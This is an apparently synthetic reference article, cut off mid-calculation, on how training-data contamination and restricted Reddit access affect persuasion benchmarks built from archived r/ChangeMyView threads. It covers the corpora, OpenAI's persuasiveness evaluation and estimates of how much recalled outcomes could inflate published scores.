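# Training-data contamination and access to Reddit data in persuasion benchmarks built from archived ChangeMyView threads

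## What a benchmark built from archived ChangeMyView threads measures

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people state an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply succeeds, the person who stated the opinion marks it publicly. That makes the forum unusual, since most arguments on the internet leave no trace of whether anybody changed their mind. Researchers have studied its discussions since the mid-2010s, and AI developers, OpenAI among them, have turned the same discussions into a test of how persuasive a language model is. The difficulty is that the discussions are public and developers train language models on public text. The training text may already have contained the opinion, the argument that won and the mark beside it.

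### From post to delta

The original poster (OP) opens a thread with a title that states the view and an explanation of the reasons for it. According to *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), an early and much reused study of the forum, the explanation must run to at least 500 characters and the OP must engage with challengers in good time. Moderators enforce both rules. Anyone may reply. If a reply changes the OP's view, the OP answers it with the character Δ, the delta, and explains why and how the view changed. DeltaBot, a program that runs on the forum, confirms the award in a further reply and keeps a leaderboard. Other users can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues count only those from the OP. This reference does the same, so a winning reply is one to which the OP awarded a delta. An archived thread is a finished discussion, including its deltas, stored in a dataset.

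*Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness* (Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues, 2020) includes a short example. An OP proposed that cars should have two horns, an angry one and an apologetic one. One reply pointed out that drivers already blink their hazard lights a few times to convey thanks or apology. Another complained that the OP had never explained why the traditional wave was not enough. The OP answered the hazard-light reply, admitted to not having known about the custom, and gave the reply a delta.

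In a dataset, the hazard-light reply counts as a success and the other reply as a failure, even though both make almost the same objection, that drivers already have a signal. The outcomes seem to have differed because of a gap in this particular OP's knowledge of driving habits.

A delta is one person's verdict on one reply, and it can stand for different degrees of change. *Change My View?* (Freeborn et al., 2026) separates full reversals of a view from modifications and from concessions, in which the OP grants a good point without giving up the view. It adds that the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts, because it is binary and one person decides whether to award it. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and that arriving early still helped among first-time participants.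 The absence of a delta is therefore weak evidence that a reply was bad.

### The two standard corpora

Tan and colleagues collected the forum's discussions from January 2013, when it opened, to August 2015. Most replies fail to persuade the original poster (OP), so a program that always predicted failure would be highly accurate on the raw threads. To avoid this, they paired each successful line of argument with the unsuccessful one in the same thread whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured this by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two replies share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out common function words. They kept only threads with at least ten challengers and opening replies of at least 50 words, and required at least three failed attempts before the OP's last reply, so that the OP had probably seen more than one argument.

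One such pair responds to an OP who wanted drivers to choose their own speed. Both commenters object that this would be unworkable on a shared road. The first asks who would define recklessness and how insurers would settle blame. The second, whose reply is longer and won the delta, describes a driver at 65 mph coming up behind one at 40.

The other standard corpus, Webis-CMV-20, comes from Al-Khatib and colleagues and runs to September 2017. Tan and colleagues correctly date the forum's foundation to January 2013. Al-Khatib and colleagues' paper and the dataset's record, *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), both give 2005, the year Reddit itself opened. The download includes a file in which each record holds a post, a winning reply, a losing reply and a similarity score for the two replies, so any copy of the file contains both the questions and the answers.

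| | Tan and colleagues | Webis-CMV-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Threads from | January 2013 to August 2015 | the forum's start to September 2017 |
| Discussion threads | 20,626 | 65,169 |
| Posts and replies | 1,260,266 | 3,449,917 |
| Items for predicting deltas | 4,263 matched pairs | 16,050 replies, 8,247 of them winning |
| Losing replies chosen for | similar vocabulary | similar length |

The last row matters more than one might expect because longer replies win more often. On the pairs of Tan and colleagues, a classifier that uses only word count picks the winner 60% of the time from the opening replies and 66% of the time from the challengers' full lines of argument. On Webis-CMV-20, where Al-Khatib and colleagues chose losing replies of similar length, the same method is right 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. A model could therefore get a respectable score on the older corpus by picking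 the longer reply, but lose most of its advantage over chance on the newer one.

The word "heldout" in these papers can also mislead a present-day reader. Tan and colleagues divide their corpus by date into a "training" part (18,363 threads) and a "heldout" part (2,263 threads, from 8 May 2015 on). The split kept the heldout threads out of the data used to fit their own small classifiers, but a language model whose developer later gathered text from the web could have been trained on threads from both parts, because both were public by then.

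### Three test designs

Researchers use these threads in at least three ways, which differ in what the model has to produce and what counts as a right answer.

In a prediction test, the model is given a post and one or more replies and predicts which reply won a delta, or whether a given reply did. Its answers are scored against the deltas the OP actually awarded. Tan and colleagues ran this test before large language models, using classifiers based on wording. A classifier that compared the reply's vocabulary with the post's reached 65.1% accuracy on the held-out pairs, against 59.6% for one that used only the reply's words. They also ran a harder version, in which the classifier was given only the post and had to predict whether anyone would change the OP's mind. It scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and human annotators in a pilot did no better than guessing.

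Recent versions use a language model for the task. Freeborn and colleagues cut each thread off at a random intermediate turn and ask a forecaster whether a delta will follow later. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses 1,600 exchanges from the Tan corpus, half of them successful, and presents each one in two prompts. In the first, the model must judge whether the reply changed the poster's view but isn't told which platform the exchange came from. The second contains the same text but names r/ChangeMyView as the source and explains how deltas work. If a model's answers improve with the second prompt, it may be using stored knowledge of the forum or may simply understand the task better.

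In a writing test, the model sees only the post and writes a reply, which is then compared with human replies. Historical labels can't be used to score the model's reply because the OP never saw it. OpenAI's evaluation, described below, is a writing test that uses human raters. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) uses the same set-up to compare social signals in the texts, such as trust and similarity, rather than how convincing they are. In that study, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT models wrote one counter-argument per post on social and political topics, and the human texts were 7,254 winning replies.

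In a role-play test, the model plays the OP and states whether a reply has changed "its" view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, ran this test with 2,262 posts from the Tan corpus. They paired each winning reply with a random losing one from the same thread, which gave 3,016 pairs, and showed every reply separately to eight models. They scored the answers against the real deltas with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models ranged from 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.178 (GPT-5.5). Because exactly half the replies were winners, a kappa of 0.178 means that GPT-5.5 agreed with the OP on about 59% of replies, compared with 50% by chance. This is not comparable with the older classifiers' 65.1%, because they chose between two replies side by side and the pairs were matched differently.

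Chen and colleagues then changed only the perspective, asking the same models to judge the same replies as outside observers predicting the OP's reaction. In the role of the OP, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had accepted replies too readily, with wrong acceptances making up 37.6% of all its judgments and wrong rejections 8.0%. When it judged as an observer, wrong acceptances fell to 8.6% and wrong rejections rose to 38.2%. All eight models shifted toward predicting that the OP had not changed their mind. A score from one design therefore cannot substitute for a score from another, even when the threads are identical.

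Another reason not to replace human judges with a role-playing model is that the human OPs in this corpus rewarded replies that introduced words absent from the post, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them did with the humans. A persuader that scored well with such a judge might have learned mainly to write replies that models favour.

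Contamination affects the three designs differently. In prediction and role-play tests, the answers are public, because the delta appears in the thread, in DeltaBot's confirmation and in the published pair files. A writing test has no answer key, but a model could still reuse the argument that worked, or the forum's style of arguing, from its training data.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation

The best-known writing test is the one OpenAI used in its safety assessments. At the time persuasion was one of four risk categories in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for deciding which models it may release, and a model that scored above "Medium" in any category after safety measures could not go out. OpenAI (2025), in its *o3-mini System Card* of 31 January, sets out the procedure:

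1. OpenAI collects existing posts from r/ChangeMyView.
2. It collects existing persuasive human replies as a baseline (whether all of these are winning replies is not clear from the description).
3. It prompts the model to write a reply that might persuade the OP.
4. Human evaluators see the post with either a human or an AI reply, and grade how persuasive the reply is from 1 to 5 with the help of a rubric.
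5. OpenAI gathers 3,000 such evaluations and compares the grades of human and AI replies.

The result is a persuasiveness percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply:

persuasiveness percentile = 100 × P(grade of model reply > grade of human reply)

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI took this as human-level persuasion, short of the "clear superhuman performance" that it places well above the 95th percentile. It rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, having tested a near-final version that it judged close enough to the released model.

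OpenAI doesn't say how the formula treats ties, although many comparisons on a five-point scale end in one. Suppose human and model replies each received the grades 1 to 5 equally often. A random pair would tie one time in five, and the model's reply would win two times in five. A model as good as the human baseline would then be at the 40th percentile if ties count for nothing, and at the 50th if each tie counts as half a win. The treatment of ties could change the conclusion for low scores, but it hardly matters for scores in the eighties.

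The calculation also compares single replies, although the word "percentile" suggests a ranking of people. It does not measure how much the model wins by. If every model reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, the model would be at the 100th percentile with a lead of only one point. The evaluators, who are not the OP, grade how persuasive a text seems to them, and nobody in the procedure has to change a view they hold. The delta, which made the forum attractive, can affect the result only through the choice of the human baseline.

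Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reports that OpenAI had placed the 2022 version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5, at the 38th percentile, o1-mini (September 2024) at the 77th, and the full o1 in the high eighties. The article describes the GPT-3.5 result as significantly less persuasive than random humans, but under the stricter treatment of ties, the 38th percentile could be close to parity with humans.

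OpenAI reported the test again on 25 February 2025 for deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the same procedure, number of evaluations (3,000) and range (80 to 90). For many of the other tests, OpenAI states whether it considers them contaminated. It labels SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, as contaminated because the benchmark is published, and it labels several question sets written by its own staff or partners as uncontaminated. It gives the ChangeMyView test neither label, although the test's posts and human replies come from a public website.

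In the same document, OpenAI announced that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. It argued that real influence operations depend on how their operators personalise content, distribute it at scale and repeat it over time, none of which is captured by a test of single texts. Seven weeks later, OpenAI first applied the second version of its Preparedness Framework in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* of 16 April (OpenAI, 2025). The framework's three tracked categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and no longer include persuasion. This dates the end of persuasion as a tracked category, but not when OpenAI last ran the ChangeMyView test or last published a score from it.

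### What it means for a model to have seen a thread

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. When OpenAI calls a published benchmark contaminated, it reasonably assumes contamination because the benchmark is public, but does not measure it.

Recall occurs when a model reproduces, at test time, text or outcomes from its training data. Contamination does not guarantee recall, since a model may retain nothing usable from a thread that appeared once among billions of documents. In a prediction test on the car-horn thread, recall would mean picking the hazard-light reply because of a stored association between that reply and the delta. In a writing test, it would mean producing the hazard-light argument from the old thread, whereas the human challenger had to think of it. A browsing system that looks up the old thread during the test is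 not using recall, although this may damage the score about as much.

A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data ends, according to its developer. If that date is right, a thread that began after it cannot have been in the data, but an earlier thread may or may not have been. The two standard corpora end in August 2015 and September 2017, at least five years before ChatGPT appeared, so a cutoff cannot show that their threads were absent from the training data of any of the language models above.

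Someone who wants to build or judge such a benchmark therefore needs to know whether the model has seen the threads and who can obtain others. The obvious remedy is to use threads posted after the model's training cutoff, but since 2023 Reddit has restricted who may collect them. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, has a licence to Reddit's data that most outside researchers lack.

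## How Reddit threads enter training data

Few developers publish the text they train on, but many publish some account of where it came from. These accounts can often show whether a thread could have reached a model, and sometimes in what form. The form matters because a corpus may include only part of a thread. A model trained on the post has already seen the test question. If the data also included the winning reply, the model has an argument to reuse. If the training text also shows which reply received the delta, it identifies that argument as the one that worked.

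### What Dolma kept

The best-documented route is through Pushshift, the third-party archive that supplied most academic Reddit datasets before 2023. AI developers downloaded its files, which were open to anyone. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open training corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that they built at the Allen Institute for AI. The corpus's Reddit portion, about 377 million documents, came from Pushshift. The paper lists this portion as 80 billion tokens in one place and 89 billion in another; either figure is roughly 3% of the corpus.

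The Reddit material runs from December 2005 to March 2023. That takes in the first ten years of r/ChangeMyView, including the whole period of both standard corpora. Soldaini and colleagues then removed:

- posts shorter than 400 characters, comments shorter than 500, and anything longer than 40,000;
- comments with fewer than three votes, counted as upvotes minus downvotes;
- text that its author had deleted, that moderators had taken down, or that its author had marked as "over 18";
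- everything from a list of 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums;
- documents that their filters flagged as toxic or as containing personal details such as email addresses, and duplicate documents.

r/ChangeMyView requires posts to have at least 500 characters, so practically all of them meet Dolma's 400-character minimum. Dolma's vote threshold applies only to comments. Most of the forum's posts should therefore be in Dolma, unless r/ChangeMyView is on the public list of excluded forums.

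Replies are more likely to be filtered out. A two-sentence reply that won a delta by pointing out an overlooked fact would be missing. Longer replies win more often, so the length filter probably removes a larger share of the losing replies. A model trained on Dolma may therefore have been trained on only the winning reply in a pair. Even without a label, that reply might be more familiar to the model, which could be enough for it to pick the winner when forced to choose between the two.

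Soldaini and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a document, because Reddit's data interface delivers posts and comments as separate, linked records. They tried three versions. The first treats every post and every comment as a separate document. The second joins comments from the same thread into a dialogue and leaves the post separate. The third puts the post and all its comments into one document, with indentation to show who is replying to whom. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on each version and compared them on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Models trained on the first version did best, perhaps because the formatting needed to join a thread interferes with learning, and the team adopted that version.

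They made this choice for performance, but it also limits what a model can learn about deltas. In Dolma, the hazard-light reply from the car-horn thread would be a separate paragraph about drivers blinking their lights, if it was long enough to be kept. Nothing in that document connects it to the OP's proposal or records that it earned a delta. DeltaBot's confirmation would also be a separate document, but it is usually too short to be kept.

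The separation is incomplete in two ways. First, the OP's explanation of a delta can be kept as its own document if it is at least 500 characters long. If it restates the winning argument, the model is trained on the argument and the verdict together, without the original reply. Second, OPs edit their posts. In a March 2016 tutorial, Tan, first author of the older corpus, removes lines that begin with "edit" before training a classifier to predict whether an OP will change their mind. Tan invites readers to leave those lines in and see how over-optimistic the result becomes, presumably because OPs use edits to announce that somebody has persuaded them. A copy of the post taken after such an edit can reveal the outcome, and if the edit names the persuader or repeats the argument, it can also reveal the winner.

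Dolma's software can also flag training text that matches a supplied list of test items, but this protects only the tests on that list. Soldaini and colleagues chose their evaluation sets with contamination in mind, and none of those sets comes from r/ChangeMyView.

### Corpora that keep the conversation together

Other developers used the same archive and preserved the order of replies. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes BlenderBot, a chatbot whose training data included 1.5 billion Reddit comments from Pushshift up to July 2019. The model learned to generate each comment from the thread above it. When the comment was an OP's delta reply, the model had to generate it from a thread containing the original post and the winning argument, a task close to the prediction test.

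It is doubtful that the model could use much of this. The developers cut both the context and the response to 128 tokens. At about four characters per token, the shortest post the forum allows would fill nearly all of that, leaving little room for the reply. They also dropped comments more than seven levels deep, which removed deltas at the end of long exchanges.

*OPT* (2022), which introduces a family of language models from Meta AI, lists the same processed Reddit data among five sources for its largest model, OPT-175B. According to Soldaini and colleagues, who compiled developers' disclosures, the OPT team kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which shrank the Reddit data by 66%. A delta would therefore survive only if it was in the longest chain. The car-horn OP conceded after a single reply, so that chain was very short. If two other users had quarrelled at length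 elsewhere in the thread, the OPT team would have kept their exchange instead. When an OP gave way after a long exchange, the data is more likely to include the winning argument followed by the delta.

A model built on another model also inherits its exposure to Reddit threads. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a later chatbot in three sizes, and the two larger versions, with 30 and 175 billion parameters, start from OPT. A reader who checks only the extra dialogue training for those two versions could miss the Reddit threads in OPT's training data.

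### WebText is something else

Many accounts of AI training data mention Reddit because of WebText, the corpus OpenAI assembled for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes) and trained on the text of those pages. WebText could therefore include a news article shared on Reddit, but not the Reddit discussion about it. This means WebText is not evidence that OpenAI's models had trained on Reddit discussions, though people sometimes cite it as such. OpenWebText, a public imitation, follows the same approach.

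Dolma used votes to filter Reddit comments, while WebText used them to filter links. Soldaini and colleagues may add to the confusion by mentioning WebText and OpenWebText when they explain Dolma's vote threshold. OPT's training data includes both kinds of material, with threads from Pushshift and web pages from OpenWebText2, a later collection chosen through Reddit links. Only the threads are evidence about r/ChangeMyView. In a document that gives no further detail, "Reddit-derived" data could be either.

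### Web crawls and stray copies

A developer who never used Pushshift may still have collected threads from the open web. Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of over 250 billion web pages gathered since 2007. Dolma, for example, uses 25 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. The crawl date matters more than the thread date, since a 2014 discussion that was still online in 2020 could be in a 2020 snapshot.

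A crawled Reddit page would be a richer source than Dolma's separate comments because it keeps the post, replies and deltas together. It would also be less complete, because Reddit hides part of a long discussion until the reader asks for more, and cleaning removes some of what is left. Soldaini and colleagues deleted paragraphs from Dolma's web portion that did not end in punctuation, a rule that would remove a line containing only a username or a Δ.

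There is little direct evidence of how many Reddit pages such corpora contain. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors on whether test sets had turned up in training corpora and models. According to one report, C4, a widely used corpus filtered from an April 2019 crawl, contains text from the test part of reddit_tifu, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where people recount their blunders. Reddit text therefore did get into C4, although the report doesn't establish whether it came from Reddit's own pages or from copies elsewhere. The paper lists no ChangeMyView dataset among its test sets for training corpora, but this is weak evidence that the corpora contain none, because volunteers chose what to check and mostly checked popular benchmarks.

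The research datasets are another possible source, and a worse one because they include the answers. Tan has offered the older corpus for download since 2016 as a 321 MB compressed archive, with one folder for the matched pairs and a field in each post's record showing whether the OP awarded a delta. A crawler that collects text from web pages would normally skip such an archive. An unpacked copy on GitHub, the largest public host for program code, would be more exposed, because developers also train on files from GitHub. Soldaini and colleagues filtered files in JSON and CSV, two common dataset formats, out of the code portion of Dolma. The older corpus is stored in JSON, so a copy in that format would not have reached Dolma by this route. Other developers may have applied no such filter.

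Some thread outcomes are described in ordinary prose. Tan's tutorial, a web page, prints a complete post by an OP who wanted taxation to be voluntary, followed by the label "False" and a remark that nobody had persuaded this poster. Any crawl that includes the page contains both the post and its outcome. Research papers also print posts with their outcomes as worked examples, and Dolma contains about 40 million open-access papers. Very few threads are affected, but someone assembling test items should leave out the famous ones.

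### Preference data: votes, not deltas

Developers also use Reddit to teach models which of two answers people prefer. They usually train a second model, called a preference model, on pairs of answers with the better one marked, then use its scores to adjust the first model. Reddit has many such pairs, including some from r/ChangeMyView.

Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* is the main public example. It holds 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. About 11% of the pairs (41,646) are from r/ChangeMyView, with 38,173 for training, 1,637 for validation and 1,836 for testing. Only three forums, on cooking and engineering, contribute more. The files are openly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where the dataset's page lists a 149 MB training file for r/ChangeMyView.

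The labels in these files are easy to mistake for deltas. Each record contains a post, two replies made directly to it, and a mark showing which reply is "preferred", which is exactly the layout of a delta prediction test. But the preference comes from the votes of everyone who read the thread. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so Stanford NLP counted one comment as preferred to another only if it came later and still had the higher score. (One of the selection rules on the dataset's page has the order the wrong way round. The introduction and the description of the data fields agree on the later comment.)

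A reply can therefore be preferred in SHP even if it failed to change the OP's mind. Onlookers vote for arguments they like, and many of them may have disagreed with the OP from the start. A model that memorized SHP's labels would give the wrong answer on a delta test wherever voters and the OP favored different replies. Researchers could measure how often this happens by matching SHP's post and comment identifiers against a corpus with deltas.

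SHP also excludes most traces of the delta. Stanford NLP removed comments by the original poster (OP), including every delta reply from an OP, and removed edited posts, so edits can't reveal a delta either. The dataset keeps the post and, in some pairs, the winning reply, with no sign that it won. Its coverage is also limited, because the selection began with each forum's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and reached at most 7,500 posts per forum, compared with more than 65,000 threads in Webis-CMV-20.

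SHP stores each forum's data in its own directory, so a paper that reports training on SHP may not have used the r/ChangeMyView part. The dataset was still in use in 2026, when *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* evaluated on four of its domains. Readers need to know which four before drawing any conclusion about exposure.

An earlier dataset included more of the conversation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports 1.1 million training pairs made from Pushshift data. The researchers used about fifty forums that they considered high quality, including r/ChangeMyView. For each post, they took two sequences of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labeled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The model saw the post, the comments leading up to the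 last one, and the usernames. The researchers removed comments by bots, so DeltaBot's confirmations should be gone, but nothing in the procedure removes an OP's own delta reply. In some of these sequences, a model could have read the post, the reply that earned the delta, and the OP's concession in order, even though the label measured upvotes.

The same paper excluded another forum, AmItheAsshole, because it overlapped with a dataset used elsewhere in the study. The researchers were evidently checking for overlap with their own data, and in 2021 they had no ChangeMyView test to check against. Stanford NLP notes that Anthropic did not release the pairs, so outsiders can't check whether they include a particular thread.

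### Licensed data

Google and OpenAI have licences for Reddit's content, so they can obtain the threads, but the licences don't show whether either company trained a given model on them, or in what format. If a licensed feed has the structure that Soldaini and colleagues describe, with separate, linked records, the developer could rebuild entire threads with every delta in place, or train on individual comments, as Soldaini and colleagues did.

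OpenAI's public statements do not settle this. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3 and o4-mini and is part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score AI companies on what they disclose. The first twenty indicators concern training data, and OpenAI earned a point on only one, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. It did not disclose its largest public datasets, its largest licensed sources, or a breakdown of the data by content type, which might at least have shown how much came from social media.

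OpenAI states that these two models, "like OpenAI's other o-series models", were trained on public internet data, data from third-party partners, and material from users and human trainers. The other o-series models include o1 and o3-mini, which were both run on the ChangeMyView test. Threads could have reached their training data through the public internet data or the partner data, but OpenAI doesn't name Reddit as a source of either.

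### How strong the evidence is for particular models

In the table below, "documented" means a paper or dataset page names Reddit threads as training data for the model. "Likely" means there is a specific reason to expect them in the training data, beyond the size of the web. "Unknown" covers everything else and does not mean the training data is probably free of Reddit threads.

| Model | What the documents state | Exposure to threads | Could the model have seen who won? |
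|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference models (2021) | r/ChangeMyView named as a source | Documented | Yes, where an OP's delta reply is in the sequence |
| SteamSHP (2023) | Trained on SHP, which includes r/ChangeMyView | Documented | Not from SHP |
| OLMo-1B (2024) | Trained on Dolma | Documented for Reddit, forum not named | Mainly through long delta replies and edited posts |
| OPT-175B and the larger BlenderBot 3 models (2022) | Pushshift Reddit, longest chain per thread | Documented for Reddit, forum not named | Yes, if the delta is in that chain |
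| LLaMA (2023) | Common Crawl, C4 and GitHub, no Reddit archive | Likely for some threads | Unknown |
| o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini | Public internet data and unnamed partners | Likely | Unknown |
| GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Claude (2023) | Little or nothing about specific sources | Unknown | Unknown |

Stanford NLP trained SteamSHP, a pair of preference models, on SHP and released them with the dataset. Soldaini and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on Dolma to check that the dataset worked. For both models, anyone can search the data to determine whether it includes a specific thread, beyond knowing that Reddit was a source.

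It is less clear whether LLaMA's training data included Reddit threads. Meta listed its sources in unusual detail, and Soldaini and colleagues' summary of them contains no Reddit archive, but 67% of the mixture came from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, where the contamination report found Reddit text. For LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, Meta disclosed how much data it used and that it had avoided data from its own users, but little else about the sources. A grade for LLaMA therefore doesn't apply to Llama 2, despite the similar name.

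The same caution applies to Anthropic. Its 2021 paper is the only one here in which a leading developer names r/ChangeMyView, and it is good evidence that Anthropic once held the threads and thought them worth training on. But the paper describes research models that predate Claude, so it does not establish that Claude models were trained on the threads. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew "next to nothing" about Claude's pretraining data.

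The grade of "likely" exposure for OpenAI's o-series is inferred from the licence and the company's statement that it trains on partners' data. One could reasonably put the probability higher, given how long the threads had been public, but the documents do not show which threads were in the data or whether the deltas were included. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched its training data for exact matches with exam questions and several academic benchmarks, and published the overlap. The same search, run on the posts and human replies in its ChangeMyView test, would measure how much of that text was in the o-series training data.

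## How prior exposure could change a score

For most of these models, outsiders can establish only that the training data probably contained r/ChangeMyView threads. They can still estimate the effect by calculating what a model should score if it remembers a given share of the test threads, then comparing the result with published scores. Some published scores are so low that the model can't have made much use of any memory of the threads.

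### Recalled outcomes in prediction tests

Take a set of replies of which exactly half won a delta. A model recalls the outcome for a share m of them and guesses the rest at random. It is right about all of the first group and half of the second:

accuracy = m + (1 − m)/2

On such a set, chance agreement is 50% however often the model answers yes, so Cohen's kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1, which equals m. A model that recalled 30% of the outcomes and had no other way to tell winners from losers would be right 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

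The role-play test by Chen and colleagues has this balance. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.5, which had the highest kappa of the eight models (0.178), would have recalled about 18% of the outcomes, and GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest, about 8%.

Even 18% is probably too high, because a model can do better than chance without remembering anything. Chen and colleagues found that their models, taken together, favored longer replies, as the OPs did. In the older corpus, word count alone picks the winner 60% of the time when two opening replies are compared side by side. If the lengths of winners and losers follow bell curves of equal width, the same cue would be right about 57% of the time when replies are judged one by one. GPT-5.5 was right 59% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but favoring longer replies could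 account for most of GPT-5.5's margin over chance.

The upper limit on recall is higher if a model does worse than chance on replies it doesn't remember. That could happen because the models favored replies that stay close to the post and the OPs did not. If GPT-5.5 was right about only 45% of the replies it didn't remember, it must have recalled 25% of the outcomes to reach its score.

A model might also recognize only winning replies. This could happen with a model trained on Dolma, whose length filter probably keeps a larger share of winning replies than of losing ones. If the model recognizes a share r of the winning replies and answers yes to half of all other replies, kappa is r/2. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.5's result would be consistent with recognizing 36% of the winning replies.

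The prompt is also a problem, because a model could have stored the outcome and still answered from its own opinion of the argument. In the role of the OP, the model had to judge whether its original claim still represented what it believed. The prompt used the word "delta" but described the setting only as an online forum. The observer prompt should draw out a stored outcome better because it asks for a prediction, but it didn't for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose published error rates imply a kappa of 0.088 in the role of the OP and 0.064 as an observer. The model gave the same answer under both prompts for only 41% of replies, though it should have done so whenever it firmly remembered the outcome.

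The models' agreement with one another also seems to come more from similar preferences than from memorized outcomes. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the two that agreed least agreed with each other more than GPT-5.5 agreed with the OPs. Memorization of the real outcomes can't explain this, because it would have raised the models' agreement with the OPs as well.

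Three other studies used different threads, models and prompts. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) tested whether two open models, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-oss 20B, could tell if a whole discussion had led to a delta. The discussions came from Webis-CMV-20 and dealt with health, migration, climate or European integration. The models received no examples and could answer only yes or no. Both performed close to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random discussion with a delta above a random one without, and it was 0.523 for Qwen and 0.504 for GPT-oss. Giving the models a map of which arguments supported or attacked others made almost no difference.

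The arithmetic above also applies to yes-or-no answers, where the recalled share is 2 × AUC − 1, or about 5% for Qwen and 1% for GPT-oss. The dataset has 384 discussions, but the accuracies reported for these two models correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 291, so Bhargava and colleagues may have scored them on a subset. If so, the subset contained 158 deltas, and Qwen predicted 40, 25 of them correctly. With so few discussions, sampling error alone would allow a recalled share of up to about 12%. Both models are also small by current standards, and larger models tend to memorize more.

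*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser ceiling. The paper tests whether an OP's earlier Reddit activity helps a model predict deltas. Without that activity, the AUC was 0.568 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.642 for GPT-4o mini and 0.654 for Llama 3.3 70B, which would allow recalled shares of up to 14%, 28% and 31%.

These numbers are higher partly because the test is probably easier. Its 168 posts have an average of 2.5 winning comments and 35 losing ones, and Park and colleagues don't describe matching losers to winners by length or wording. A model could therefore score much better just by rejecting short comments. They kept all posts by the same OP in one part of the data so that the components they trained couldn't learn about the test users, but this doesn't change what Llama or GPT-4o mini had seen in earlier training.

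In *Change My View?*, Freeborn and colleagues asked for forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10 and converted them to probabilities. They calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and compared it with the score from always forecasting the overall delta rate. The resulting skill score is 0 for forecasts as accurate as this reference and 1 for perfect forecasts. Recall would affect skill much as it affects kappa, since a model that recalled a share m of outcomes with certainty and otherwise forecast the overall rate would have a skill of m.

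The actual skills were negative, at −0.222 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.350 for the 70B version. This measure penalizes confident errors heavily, which could have hidden some real memory. Freeborn and colleagues removed much of that penalty by rescaling the forecasts with a small amount of data. The skills rose to −0.022 and −0.030 but stayed below zero. The models had also received the exact text of the opening post and the replies up to the cut, and a long verbatim passage should be a good cue for recall.

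| Study | Best model | Its score | Share of outcomes it could have recalled, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | kappa 0.178 | 18% |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Qwen3.6 27B | AUC 0.523 | 5% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | AUC 0.654 | 31% |
| *Change My View?* | Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled | skill −0.022 | none |

The threads may still have been in the training data, but contamination can't have inflated these prediction scores by much, because the scores are low. If a model reached a kappa of 0.6 on these old threads, the first things to check would be whether it had memorized them and whether a delta had been left in the prompt by mistake, since no one has come near that level using ordinary cues.

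Prior exposure could also change scores when researchers use a role-playing model to judge new replies written by another model. The judge cannot have memorized an outcome for a new reply, but if it has memorized the thread, it may favor a reply that repeats the argument that won. A writing model trained on the same threads is more likely to produce that argument, which would add to the effect. None of the four studies tested for this.

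### Copied arguments in writing tests

In a writing test, the extreme case is a model that reproduces the winning reply from the old thread word for word. Its score then depends almost entirely on which human replies it is compared with.

If the human baseline consists of winning replies, the model's texts are exactly as good as the baseline. The model then scores 50% if a tie counts as half a win.

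Now suppose that the baseline is a random one of the k human replies to the same post, that one of them won the delta, and that raters always grade that one highest. With probability 1/k the model meets its own text and ties. Otherwise it wins:

score = (1 − 1/k) + 1/(2k) = 1 − 1/(2k)

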